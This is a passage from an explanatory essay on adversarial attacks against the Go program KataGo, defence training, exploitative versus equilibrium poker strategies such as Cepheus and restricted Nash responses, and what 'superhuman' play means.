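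where the exploiter may use no more computing per move than a does. Nobody can try every way of training an exploiter, so each successful attack gives only an upper limit on C_p. For example, an exploiter that took 3,671 days on one graphics processor won 75% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. The 25% level for that network is therefore at most 3,671 days, but a cheaper attack may exist.

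The 50% level can't exceed the compute used to train the victim. No experiment is needed to show this, because repeating the victim's training would produce an equal player, which would win half the games. If the attacker can copy the victim's network, the 50% level is zero. Tseng and colleagues rule out copying by giving the attacker only the limited access used in the original attack on KataGo.

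Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results against an exploiter improve when it searches more. The natural baseline is how fast its results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the exploiter than against the copy, the program cannot easily overcome the weakness by searching more.

### What three defences did to the price

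Tseng and colleagues tested a defence by training new exploiters against it. The table gives the exploiters' win rates at different numbers of victim visits, and their total training compute as a share of the victim's. All the exploiters used 600 visits, and all but the "gift" exploiter won by capturing rings.

| Victim | Exploiter | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Share of victim's compute |
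|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | original | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | adapted from the original | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | adapted again | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | adapted again | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of defence | from the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
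| After nine rounds of defence | newly trained | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | adapted from the original | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The 10% in the first row is lower than the 14% given earlier because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, 21,681 days on one graphics processor.

#### Training on hand-made positions

The KataGo project has used this defence since December 2022. It starts a small share of self-play games from handwritten positions that contain rings, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. The updated networks stopped losing to the original exploiter. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the December 2023 network, which had been trained this way for a year.

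One of their exploiters found a weakness unrelated to rings. The victim gives away two stones for no benefit, apparently expecting to capture one back. But superko, a rule against repeating an earlier board position, blocks the recapture. One of the exploiter's dead groups then comes back to life, which a person would prevent by not giving the stones away. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives the moves that superko forbids as input, and because giving up the stones would not have helped even without the rule.

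In February 2024 the project added positions from this attack and from the newest ring attack to its training. By May the gift exploiter's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0% in 200 games, and the ring exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older ring exploiter to the May network, and the adapted exploiter won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits with a larger, oblong ring. They stopped training while its win rate was still rising, because games against a victim with a lot of search now required a lot of compute.

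The new exploiter's 9% share of KataGo's training compute includes the compute used to train the earlier exploiters it was developed from. The last step took 293 days on one graphics processor, about 0.7% of the May network's total. Someone who already has a working exploiter may therefore need far less compute to train the next one than the table suggests.

#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

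The team also ran the contest themselves, starting from the undefended 2022 network. In each round they trained the victim against the latest exploiter, then trained the exploiter against the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its games against the exploiter and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at normal Go. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's summary, compares the process with the arms race in cybersecurity.

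Each new victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the exploiter it had trained on, and it also beat the exploiters from earlier rounds. The final victim still lost 42% of its games against the ninth exploiter at 65,536 visits, a thousand times the estimated threshold for superhuman play.

Tseng and colleagues trained another exploiter from an early starting point to test the defended program against an attacker who had not followed the contest. This exploiter used 1,401 days of computing and won 81% of its games when the victim used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Another exploiter, which begins by passing several times, fell from 91% to 5% over the same range. Against these two exploiters, the defended program has a good deal of inference-compute robustness, since eight times as much search cuts its losses to 5% or less.

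The ninth exploiter won 59% of its games against the victim at 4,096 visits, so the 4% does not show that the victim is safe there. That exploiter had never trained against more than 512 visits either. Tseng and colleagues compared six exploiters, of which three kept winning against victims with far more search and three did not. The successful three may have kept winning because they had more training. The starting point may also matter, but two of the six do not fit that explanation well.

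In earlier rounds, too, failed attacks made victims look more robust than they were. The exploiters in rounds five, six and eight did badly against their victims at 16 visits or more, but the ninth exploiter beat all of those victims at 4,096 visits. The earlier exploiters had probably settled on a poor version of the attack and kept refining it.

The defence also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With both sides at 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defended one, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Tseng and colleagues had accepted such a loss when they chose to play so many games against exploiters. The rules of Go don't force this trade-off, since a perfect player would be best on both measures.

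#### Changing the network

The remaining defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch by self-play. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at about the level of the best humans, which *Adversarial policies in Go* describes as "just shy of superhuman". It won two of three games against professionals.

Without further training, the original exploiter won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After adapting, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11.

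The 467% in the table is high largely because the transformer had only 563 days of training, compared with tens of thousands for KataGo. Most of the exploiter's compute went into the original attack. Adapting it took 409 more days, less than it took to train the victim. When victims' training compute differs this much, the exploiter's compute as a share of the victim's is a poor measure of how hard a weakness is to find.

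In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two networks of the same depth on a million games between strong amateurs. One was purely convolutional, and the other was a hybrid that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. The hybrid won 60.9% of its games against a set of early KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network.

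They then had both networks play the original exploiter from 24 positions that already contained a ring, taken from its games with KataGo. They played 30 games from each position. The exploiter's attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the hybrid. The hybrid's predictions of who would own the stones in the ring were also much more accurate.

This is good evidence that the hybrid handles rings better, but the test used a known attack. KataGo's networks cut a known exploiter's win rate from 65% to 3% and then lost to the next exploiter. Ju and colleagues did not train an exploiter against the hybrid, so it is unknown how hard a new weakness would be to find.

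### Why the next attack costs the defender more

In the nine-round experiment, defence training took a total equivalent to 282 days on one graphics processor, and attack training took 5,114. A typical round took about a month of computing for the defender and about a year and a half for the attacker. By these figures alone, defence requires much less computing than attack.

Defending against a known attack is easy. The exploiter's games show which positions the victim misjudges and how those positions turn out, so the victim only has to learn to judge them correctly. A network that already plays very well can do this in a few days of training.

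However, what it learns is narrow. Over the nine rounds, the exploiters kept building rings and changed mainly what they put inside them. The first made a small living group there, the second a very large one, and the seventh and eighth used ko, a shape in which players take turns capturing a single stone. The ninth made a tiny diamond. A person who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, because the same answer works against each, but the victims had to learn it again each time.

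A defender can't train against an attack that nobody has found yet, so defending against the next attack also means finding it. This added search makes defense take more resources than attack, when it would otherwise take fewer. The attacker needs only one variation that works, and in these experiments can look for it after the victim has stopped changing.

Tseng and colleagues suggest three ways to help the defender. More efficient methods of finding attacks would let a defender train against many more of them. The resources needed to find attacks were the main limit on their own experiment. Training methods from game theory that keep a varied group of opponents, or that aim directly at an equilibrium, might discover and fix the weakness to ring attacks without anyone pointing it out. A program could also keep learning while an attacker is probing it, but this would change what is measured,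 because exploitability is defined for a fixed strategy.

### KataGo since 2024

The most recent KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024. KataGo began releasing stronger networks of a larger design that month, but the researchers would have had to change their software substantially to test them. The researchers' results do not cover these networks or the new design that followed in July 2026.

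Published exploiters go out of date quickly. One that won most of its games against the December 2023 network was nearly useless five months later, so a player who tried an old attack on a current KataGo could easily fail. But an expert can still learn new attacks by studying the exploiters' games. People have replicated both the newest ring attack against the December 2023 network and the attack on the transformer.

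The compute needed to train a new ring exploiter did not clearly rise across the networks that researchers tested. Between May 2023 and May 2024, while KataGo continued to train on rings, the latest exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% to 75%, and its total training compute stayed between 9% and 13% of KataGo's. The attackers also gained experience during that year, so the higher win rates may not mean that KataGo became easier to beat. But these results make it unlikely that more of the same training would be enough to protect the newer networks.

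## When the safest poker strategy wins less from weak players

The attacks on KataGo showed that a program with excellent average results can have a poor worst case. Conversely, a poker strategy with almost no exploitability can win less from weak players than a strategy that a prepared opponent would beat heavily.

### Which mistakes equilibrium play punishes

An equilibrium strategy guarantees the game value against every opponent, but it uses the same probabilities against all of them. It therefore profits only from mistakes that lose money against those probabilities.

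We can find the mistakes that lose to the equilibrium strategy by listing every plan the opponent could follow and what each earns against that strategy. Several plans usually tie for the best result. An opponent who uses only those plans gives up nothing, even when mixing them in badly wrong proportions. An opponent who chooses a plan that earns c less than the best, with probability x, gives up x · c per game on average.

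In rock-paper-scissors, every move breaks even on average against the uniform strategy, so no opponent loses to it in the long run. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts this with poker, where people make mistakes that lose money to an equilibrium strategy. Folding an unbeatable hand is one. But a player who bluffs too often may lose nothing to the equilibrium strategy in a spot where it also bluffs some of the time.

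*StratFormer* uses test opponents whose mistakes lose nothing against an equilibrium strategy. The paper creates twelve of them from an equilibrium of Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, by changing the probabilities only in situations where the equilibrium mixes between actions. One is a "maniac" who raises far too often. A best response would win 1.26 big blinds a hand from the maniac, but the equilibrium strategy won 0.018. The equilibrium strategy's results against the twelve opponents ranged from −0.047 to +0.041. In theory they are all zero, and the differences are luck.

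Most weak players make both kinds of mistake. Timbers and colleagues trained a Leduc player for 100,000 games with A2C, a general-purpose learning method that is not known to approach an equilibrium. A best response would win 2.39 chips a hand from this player, slightly more than from one that acts at random. A near-equilibrium strategy, computed with 1,000 rounds of the algorithm that produced Cepheus, won 0.72 chips a hand from it, or about 30% of what a best response would win.

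In liar's dice, a bluffing game, the same comparison gave 0.655 out of a possible 0.79, or 83%. These percentages are rough because each match lasted only 1,024 games, but the difference between the two games is large. The amount of possible winnings an equilibrium strategy misses depends on which mistakes the opponent makes, and exploitability does not distinguish between those mistakes.

### Cepheus against programs and people

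Bowling and colleagues measured this gap in limit hold'em by playing Cepheus against older programs from the University of Alberta whose exact exploitability they knew. Each match lasted two million hands, and the error margins on Cepheus's winnings were under 3 mbb/h.

| Program | Won by a perfect opponent (mbb/h) | Won by Cepheus (mbb/h) | Cepheus's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 | 9% |
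| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 | 9% |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 | 4% |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 | 8% |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 | 8% |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 | 25% |

Cepheus won every match, but with one exception it took less than a tenth of the available money from each of these programs. They were also approximate equilibrium strategies, so they rarely made the crude errors that lose to any sound player. Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than its predecessors did, although it was much more exploitable than they were. Its designers had solved the game in separate fragments, which let them distinguish more situations but removed any guarantee about its worst-case losses.

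People lost far more to Cepheus. After the first publication in January 2015, visitors to the project's website played about 3.6 million hands against it under 39,564 usernames, and it won 169.9 ± 5.2 mbb/h. Most visitors quit before finishing a single 100-hand match, so this average is weak evidence of how good players would do.

To separate skill from luck, Bowling and colleagues kept only the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands and split each player's hands into two halves. They ranked the players into fifths by their results in one half and measured Cepheus's winnings in the other. Cepheus won 225 mbb/h from the lowest fifth, then 195, 119, 106 and 87 from the highest. Even the highest fifth lost more to Cepheus than any of the programs did, and more than the professional benchmark of 50 mbb/h.

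Cepheus therefore profits quite effectively from human mistakes without searching for them. Nobody knows what share of the possible winnings it took, because computing a best response requires the opponent's complete strategy, which people cannot write down.

### Would a professional win more?

Neil Burch, one of Cepheus's creators, thought a human expert might do better than the program against a poor player. Koebler paraphrases the remark in *This Robot Is the Best Limit Texas Hold'Em Player in the World*, an article for Vice. Burch called himself very bad at poker and said a professional could end up winning more from him than Cepheus would. He added that Cepheus plays carefully against him "on the off chance that I might be a good player".

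The professional David Sklansky made the same point to Bloomberg, saying that someone like him would "destroy that beginner to a greater degree". Card Player's *How Supercomputers Will Transform The Way We Learn Poker* repeats his comment and quotes Tim Reiff, a former professional who wrote a successful no-limit program. Reiff thought people should probably concentrate on exploiting their opponents, and doubted that they could play an equilibrium strategy at all, because nobody can memorise the percentages.

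Nobody seems to have tested the claim by having professionals and Cepheus play the same beginners. Cepheus won 225 mbb/h from the lowest group, which would be hard to beat because it is more than four times the professional benchmark. But that benchmark describes what professionals win from opponents who are usually much better than beginners, so the comparison does not refute Burch. He also said only that this could happen. A professional who misreads a beginner can lose money by adjusting, a risk Cepheus doesn't face.

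### The price of exploiting a weak player

In rock-paper-scissors, the gain from taking that risk is easy to calculate. Against player B from the earlier example (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the uniform strategy U wins nothing on average, while always playing rock wins an average of 0.4 a game.

If a player uses U most of the time but plays rock outright with probability p, the player gains 0.4p a game against B. An opponent who knows the strategy plays paper every time, wins all the games in which the player chose rock outright, and breaks even on average in the others, so the exploitability is p. Each unit of gain therefore adds two and a half units of exploitability. Deviating from U is worthwhile if the player is more than five-sevenths sure of facing B rather than an opponent who knows the strategy. Player A from the same example uses this mixture with p equal to 0.4.

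The player can gain twice as much for the same exploitability by taking probability only from paper, the move that loses to B's favourite. With rock at 1/3 + e, paper at 1/3 − e and scissors still at 1/3, the gain is 0.4 × 2e = 0.8e. The exploitability is only e, because an opponent who plays paper to punish the extra rock still loses to scissors a third of the time. This works until the probability of paper reaches zero, at e = 1/3. After that, the player can add rock only by playing less scissors, and each further unit of exploitability adds only 0.2 to the gain.

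| Exploitability accepted | Gain from adding rock to U | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1/3 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Accepting a third of the maximum risk therefore yields two thirds of the maximum gain. The same pattern appears in poker, where early gains add little risk and later gains add more. This is the reason to use more careful methods than mixing an equilibrium strategy with a best response.

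### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a method that finds the best exchange automatically. It starts with a model m of how the opponent plays and a number q between 0 and 1 that expresses how far to trust the model. The method then solves a modified game in which, on each hand, the opponent must follow the model with probability q and may otherwise do anything. The player does not know which case applies. The solution is the strategy a that maximises

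q · u(a, m) + (1 − q) · min over b of u(a, b).

The minimum in the second term is the game value minus the exploitability of a. Apart from a constant, the objective is therefore

q · (winnings against the model) − (1 − q) · (exploitability).

The player accepts another unit of exploitability only if doing so adds at least (1 − q)/q to winnings against the model. With q near 0 the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and with q equal to 1 it is a best response to the model. Against B in rock-paper-scissors, the solution is U for any q below 5/9. Between 5/9 and 5/6, the player plays rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third, and above 5/6 the player always plays rock.

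Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability wins more from the model, because such a strategy would score higher on the objective. Solving the modified game takes about the same work as solving the original, and each solution took less than a day on one processor.

For limit hold'em, they modeled seven programs by counting each one's actions over a few million hands. For each model, they computed a best response and a restricted response with exploitability of about 100 mbb/h. Both calculations used a simplified game that groups similar cards. The table shows how the strategies aimed at A60 did in the real game. A60 is a failed earlier program that loses more than twice as much as a player who always folds. CFR5 is a near-equilibrium strategy for the same simplified game.

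| Strategy | Won from A60 (mbb/h) | Result against CFR5 (mbb/h) | Average against all eight programs (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR5 | 93 | 0 | 56 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −620 | −142 |

The restricted response won six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium strategy, CFR5, and lost little when it played CFR5 directly. But against the seven programs other than A60, it averaged about 7 mbb/h, while CFR5 averaged 51. If those seven are equally common, the restricted response wins more overall than CFR5 when A60 makes up more than about 8% of opponents. The full best response wins more than the restricted response only when A60 makes up more than about 23%.

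Best responses were also ineffective against most programs other than their targets. Even A60, a very weak program, beat every best response aimed at a different program. Restricted responses kept much more of their value against opponents similar to their targets. The one aimed at S1399 won 105 mbb/h from its close relative S1239, compared with 111 for the response aimed at S1239 itself.

Johanson and colleagues then built two adaptive players, one with best responses and the other with restricted responses. Each had four of these counter-strategies and a learning rule that chose among them during a 1,000-hand match. Against two competition programs that neither player was designed to counter, the player with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium strategy, and the player with best responses did badly.

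If the opponent plays nothing like the model, the gain disappears, but the expected loss cannot exceed the strategy's exploitability. This guarantee fails if the exploitability figure is wrong, and in these experiments it applied only to the simplified game. Exact calculations for other programs built this way later gave exploitabilities in the hundreds of mbb/h, so the true exploitability here was probably well above 100 mbb/h.

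The method also needs a lot of data. The smallest number of hands that Johanson and colleagues found reasonable was a million, which would take a person 5,000 hours at 200 hands an hour. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling developed a version for inaccurate or incomplete information about the opponent. It can rely on its model of the opponent more in some situations than in others, so the player can stay near equilibrium where there is little evidence.

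### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response accepts a possible loss on every hand. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, set a stricter standard for repeated games, under which the player must still expect at least the game value over the whole match, against any opponent. The player can leave equilibrium play only by risking what the opponent's mistakes have already given away. The accounting works as follows:

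1. Start with a budget of zero.
2. Before each game, consider only strategies whose exploitability is no greater than the budget, and choose the one that does best against the current model of the opponent.
3. After the game, work out the expected payoff of that strategy against what the opponent actually did. Add the difference between this payoff and the game value to the budget.

The budget can never go below zero, because a strategy's expected loss cannot exceed its exploitability. The player's total expected payoff is therefore at least the game value times the number of games, even if the opponent pretends to be weak and then changes strategy.

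The expected payoff in step 3 averages over the player's own random choices. If U plays rock against scissors, the win is luck, because U was equally likely to play paper and lose. Counting that win would let the player risk winnings that didn't come from the opponent's mistakes.

In rock-paper-scissors, this method never leaves equilibrium play. The budget starts at zero, so the player must use U. Because U has an expected payoff of zero against any opponent, even one who always plays scissors, the budget stays at zero.

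Now suppose that players who run out of time forfeit the game, and B does this once. U's expected winnings for that game were 0 but it won 1, so the budget rises to 1. The player can then switch to playing rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third, which has an exploitability of 1/3. In the worst case, this uses up the budget in three games. Against B, it wins an average of 0.27 a game, which adds to the budget, and there is about a 90% chance that the budget never runs out and the player can keep exploiting B for the rest of the match.

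Such gifts are common in poker, but they are harder to count because a player does not see the cards an opponent folds. A cautious player must therefore assume that a fold was correct whenever some possible hand would justify it.

The guarantee also depends on knowing an exact equilibrium strategy and the game value. Jeary and Turrini (2023) point out in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that safe exploitation has succeeded in small games, where players typically know the equilibrium in advance. In no-limit hold'em, a program's ordinary strategy may already lose money to a prepared opponent, so a budget that starts at zero is too high.

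Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, conclude from the same problem that the traditional standard is too strict for large games. They propose a weaker one, adaptation safety, which requires that adjusting to an opponent not make a program more exploitable. Programs can meet this standard in large games, but it doesn't protect them against weaknesses they already had.

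### Programs that learn to exploit

Three projects from 2026 tried to build players that adapt during a match. All three mainly used very small games, where researchers can compute best responses exactly.

*AlphaExploitem* describes a neural network that uses the record of all previous hands against the current opponent to choose its actions. It trained against strong past versions of itself, a wider collection of its old versions, and a set of hand-written weak players. In Leduc hold'em, the set had eight weak players, including one that raises 95% of the time and one that nearly always folds. After training, the network won 1.10 big blinds a hand from these eight and 1.16 from twelve others it had not trained against.

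To find out how much of the network's profit came from adapting, its designers hid the record of past hands from it. Its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52, still more than the equilibrium strategy won. So roughly half of the profit came from learning about the particular opponent, and the rest probably came from a general style that does well against this kind of weak player.

StratFormer first learned to predict opponents' actions while playing the equilibrium strategy, then learned to move towards a best response, with a stronger push against more exploitable opponents. In 9,000 hands against each of the twelve test opponents, it won an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than the equilibrium strategy did on the same deals. Most of this gain came from the maniac, from whom it won 0.839, or two thirds of the maximum. The average gain against the other eleven opponents was 0.041.

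It also did worse than the equilibrium strategy against several mild opponents. Its largest shortfall, 0.171 a hand, was against a player who calls slightly too often. Its designers suggest it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds.

The AlphaExploitem and StratFormer papers cite results against an equilibrium strategy as evidence that the programs remain safe. AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even, and StratFormer did 0.050 worse than the equilibrium strategy does against itself. This is a weak test, because the highly exploitable maniac also roughly breaks even against the equilibrium strategy. An opponent trained specifically to beat either program might win far more.

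*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* addresses this gap by calculating the exploitability of each new strategy before using it. The program begins a match with an equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in 12 types of situation. It treats a frequency as a mistake only when the evidence clearly shows that it differs from equilibrium play, with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in the whole match. It then assumes the smallest mistake consistent with the evidence and computes restricted responses with different levels of trust in this model of the opponent. It adopts a response only if its exact exploitability is at most 0.15 chips a hand.

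The program's expected loss is therefore at most 0.15 chips a hand against any opponent, apart from a tiny error in the calculated game value. A wrong model can reduce its winnings but cannot raise its expected loss above this limit. This guarantee is looser than Ganzfried and Sandholm's, since the program may lose up to 0.15 chips on every hand without having received any gifts.

The designers tried to break the limit with opponents that knew the program's strategy. One acted as a weak player until the program adapted, then switched to a best response. The program lost 0.009 chips a hand, and a version without the limit lost 1.25. The loss stayed within the calculated bound on all 36,000 hands they audited in three small games.

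Caution makes the program slow to exploit opponents. Noticing that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% takes about a thousand observations, and an 800-hand match provides only tens of observations for each type of situation. Among twelve Leduc opponents who deviated slightly in many situations, the program found something to exploit in only one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents each made a blunder worth about 1.3 chips a hand to a best response. The program won nothing extra from them in 800 hands because the situation in which they blundered came up too rarely.

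The approach also requires computing an exact best response to every candidate strategy. Each computation takes three thousandths of a second in Leduc hold'em and far longer in limit hold'em, and is infeasible in no-limit hold'em.

### Ranking by profit and ranking by safety

The main experiment in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* compared several methods of playing against the same 24 weak opponents. The table shows each method's average gain over the equilibrium baseline in the last 160 hands of each 800-hand match, and the highest exploitability of any strategy the method used.

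| Method | Average gain (chips per hand) | Highest exploitability (chips per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted response with fixed trust of 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response checked against the limit | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Equilibrium or best response to the model, by coin flip | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Exact best response to each opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The more profitable a method is here, the less safe it is. The equilibrium strategy wins the least, and the best response, which wins the most, can lose as much as the worst strategy in the game. The middle rows show the same pattern as the rock-paper-scissors example. The coin flip earned only 0.018 chips a hand more than the checked method but was almost 14 times as exploitable.

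The last row is a ceiling that no real player could reach, because it assumes complete knowledge of the opponent from the first hand. For a player who has to learn, taking more risk does not always bring more profit. Another method played a few risky hands to test for each suspected mistake, and committed to a best response only once those hands had shown a profit. It gained just 0.034 on average and lost money to three of the 24 opponents, because it kept paying for tests that never reached a conclusion.

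## Which notion should support the claim that a program surpasses humans

People who accept the same game results still disagree about whether KataGo is superhuman. Some judge it by its score against the best players, and some by whether any person can reliably beat it. Others call it superhuman with qualifications.

### The match score decides

The most familiar argument for calling a program superhuman runs as follows:

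1. Games under agreed rules show which of two players is better.
2. The best players in the world represent human ability.
3. The program beats them, or beats other programs that do.

Brown and Sandholm called Libratus superhuman after it beat four poker specialists. Wang and colleagues, who reported the attack on KataGo, use the same standard and count a version as superhuman if its estimated Elo rating is higher than any person's. According to a reply under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is more than 500 points above the best human at 512 visits per move. A 500-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 95%.

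By the average-case standard, a program can surpass humans without winning every game. Lee Sedol won one of his five games against AlphaGo, and most observers still agreed that people no longer dominated Go.

The first step is weak because a score also depends on what the opponents know. Before the exploiter's games appeared, there was no known method for beating KataGo at full strength. By early 2023 a strong amateur had won 14 of 15 games against a version of it, though the program had not become worse.

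A defender can fairly answer that human champions are in the same position, since a champion keeps the title until a rival finds a weakness in their play. By that standard, a program can lose the title too, and KataGo has lost it against people who know the ring attack. Match scores therefore cannot settle whether a program surpasses humans until someone decides whether the opponents may study the program first.

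### People can beat it with legal moves

The 2023 post's argument also has three premises, although it does not set them out as a list:

1. A program is superhuman at a game only if people cannot reliably beat it.
2. People can reliably beat the top Go programs with legal moves and no help during the game.
3. Such a win counts as the person's own.

The evidence for the second premise is good. Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. If he was lucky, his true win rate could be as low as about 68%, but he would still be winning reliably.

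Strong programs had lost to known tricks before. Wang's team mentions ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and a complicated corner sequence called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. Developers had since fixed both weaknesses, so nobody could use them to win consistently. To the team's knowledge, the ring attack was the first exploit that consistently beat top programs using a lot of search and didn't require replaying a particular sequence of moves.

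However, "people" here means strong players. The post compares Pelrine to an international master in chess and tells readers they probably could not repeat his wins. This does not weaken the argument, because someone who says a program surpasses humans usually means all of them.

The first premise is harder to defend because nobody applies it to human players. A chess champion can lose a match to a well-prepared rival and still be far better than almost everyone else. The premise is more plausible as a claim about what readers take "superhuman" to mean.

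### Did Pelrine win, or did the computer?

One reader of the post called its title misleading. People had carried out the strategy, but a program had found it, using a training method like KataGo's and up to 14% as much computation.

The post's author replied that anyone due to play Magnus Carlsen at chess would study his games with a computer and play any refutation of his favourite openings that it found. Nobody would then say that the computer had beaten Carlsen. The same is true if the winning line comes from a friend, or from a book that Carlsen has not read. The author wrote that "it's the match score that matters most here". The same principle supports calling KataGo superhuman. The two sides disagree about how much the human player may know beforehand.

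The reader then suggested a more extreme case, in which someone trains a program to beat Carlsen by querying a simulation of him millions of times. It would be doubtful whether a person who won with that program had really beaten him.

The author argued that nobody can memorise every line a computer finds, so the computer has to supply a short recipe that the player can apply in many positions. When a human trainer supplies one, we call it a strategy or an insight and credit the player for using it well. The author would withhold credit only if the recipe took no skill to use, for example if two strange opening moves made Carlsen play at random. It would make no difference who had found the recipe.

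By this standard, Pelrine's wins were his own. Chess players may use computers before a game but not during it, and he followed the same rule. He also had to build the ring, win the race to capture it and hold enough of the rest of the board.

KataGo had been public for years, and no person is known to have found the weakness without a computer. One can still claim that unaided people could not have kept up with KataGo. But KataGo itself learned from millions of games played by computers before it met any opponent, so it would be odd to bar only the human side from using knowledge produced by machines.

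### Testing a program that cannot learn

The comparison with chess openings is imperfect because Carlsen can stop playing an opening once someone has refuted it, while KataGo keeps losing to the same plan. Another reader thought Carlsen would probably have an answer to the refutation ready.

Wang and colleagues assumed a fixed victim because developers often train a program once and release it unchanged. Critics reply that a person who lost to a ring attack would remember it, or hear about it from other players, and would not lose that way twice.

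The ability to learn from a loss matters more in a long match than in a single game. Suppose a trap works 97% of the time against any player who has not seen it. Over 20 games, a program that cannot learn loses about 19, while a person who recognises the trap after the first loss loses about one. In a single game, both are equally vulnerable.

Testing a frozen program is fair if the claim is about that program. Learning from a loss is part of human skill, and a downloaded KataGo network lacks that ability. The program's developers did respond by training later networks on positions with rings, so it would be unfair to conclude that they cannot. However, Tseng and colleagues could still train new exploiters to beat the later networks.

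Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting a program update itself while an attacker is looking for an exploit. A match against such a program would be more like a match against a person.

### Nobody has measured how exploitable people are

The exploiter trained on about a million games against KataGo and could consult KataGo's network throughout. Nobody could train this way against a human champion. A million games would take more than 450 years at six two-hour games a day, and the champion would have to forget each game before starting the next.

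We have no figure for a person's exploitability at Go or chess to compare with KataGo's. Illusions and confidence tricks show that people make predictable mistakes, but those mistakes happen outside board games. A champion might have an undiscovered weakness as bad as KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups.

The experiments do support the narrower claim that amateurs handle ring positions correctly and KataGo does not. Tseng and colleagues propose a human robustness test that relies on such comparisons, so it doesn't require measuring a person's worst case. They call a program that passes the test consistently superhuman, not just sometimes so.

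Human champions would probably fail this test as well. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz. Letting an ordinary club player make that one decision would very likely have given a better result. A program that fails the test is therefore not necessarily worse than people in this respect. The important difference is that an opponent can make KataGo repeat its mistake in nearly every game, while nobody could do that to Kramnik.

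### Could a weak player use a champion's flaw?

According to the post, Carlsen probably has no flaw like KataGo's. On this view, a program trained against him would find weaknesses and win consistently, but only another top grandmaster could exploit them. Others can easily imagine a strong amateur discovering a blind spot if they could replay the same champion thousands of times. There is no direct evidence for either view.

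Chess ratings give a rough idea of how large such a flaw would have to be. An international master rated 2,400 should score about 7% against a champion rated 2,850. To score 14 out of 15, the master would have to play like someone rated about 3,310. Exploiting the flaw would therefore have to add about 900 points to the master's rating, and nothing in competitive chess suggests that preparation can help a player that much.

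The comparison should also be with human opponents. The 17 kyu player that beats KataGo is a program that searches 600 positions a move and can consult KataGo's network. Pelrine has the best-documented human wins, and the post recommends its recipe only to people with good basic Go skills. A beginner might fail to keep the ring surrounded or lose too much elsewhere. So the ring attack shows that a strong amateur can exploit KataGo's flaw, but not that a weak human player can.

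People may have fewer crude flaws than KataGo because they learn against many kinds of opponents, including beginners with strange plans, while KataGo learned against copies of itself. But similar arguments about training have been wrong before. Wang and colleagues note that self-play tends to find easy exploits and train them away. Yet the ring attack survived self-play, even though a strong amateur can carry it out.

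### Qualified claims

In the Scientific American article, Adam Gleave says he wrestled with whether "superhuman" still applied to Go programs. He calls them "typically superhuman," and David Wu calls them "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases." Both keep the word but qualify it, because the programs beat the best people in ordinary games but people can also steer them into games they lose. A description that leaves out either fact is misleading.

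The phrase "typically superhuman" doesn't specify who chooses the games. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt come up naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. Against someone who knows the attack, they come up in almost every game. The phrase therefore describes the program well for a club player who wants a strong opponent, but poorly for an organiser who offers a prize to anyone who can beat it.

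The qualification "on average" is necessary for Go programs because many people, including Lee Sedol, assumed that these programs were unbeatable. Someone who goes by match scores might object that nobody calls Carlsen the best player "on average", but people do not assume that he is unbeatable.

Wu's version is more exact because it mentions the worst case. But "superhuman in the worst cases" can itself mean several things:

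- No person can reliably beat the program. KataGo fails this test because of Pelrine's games.
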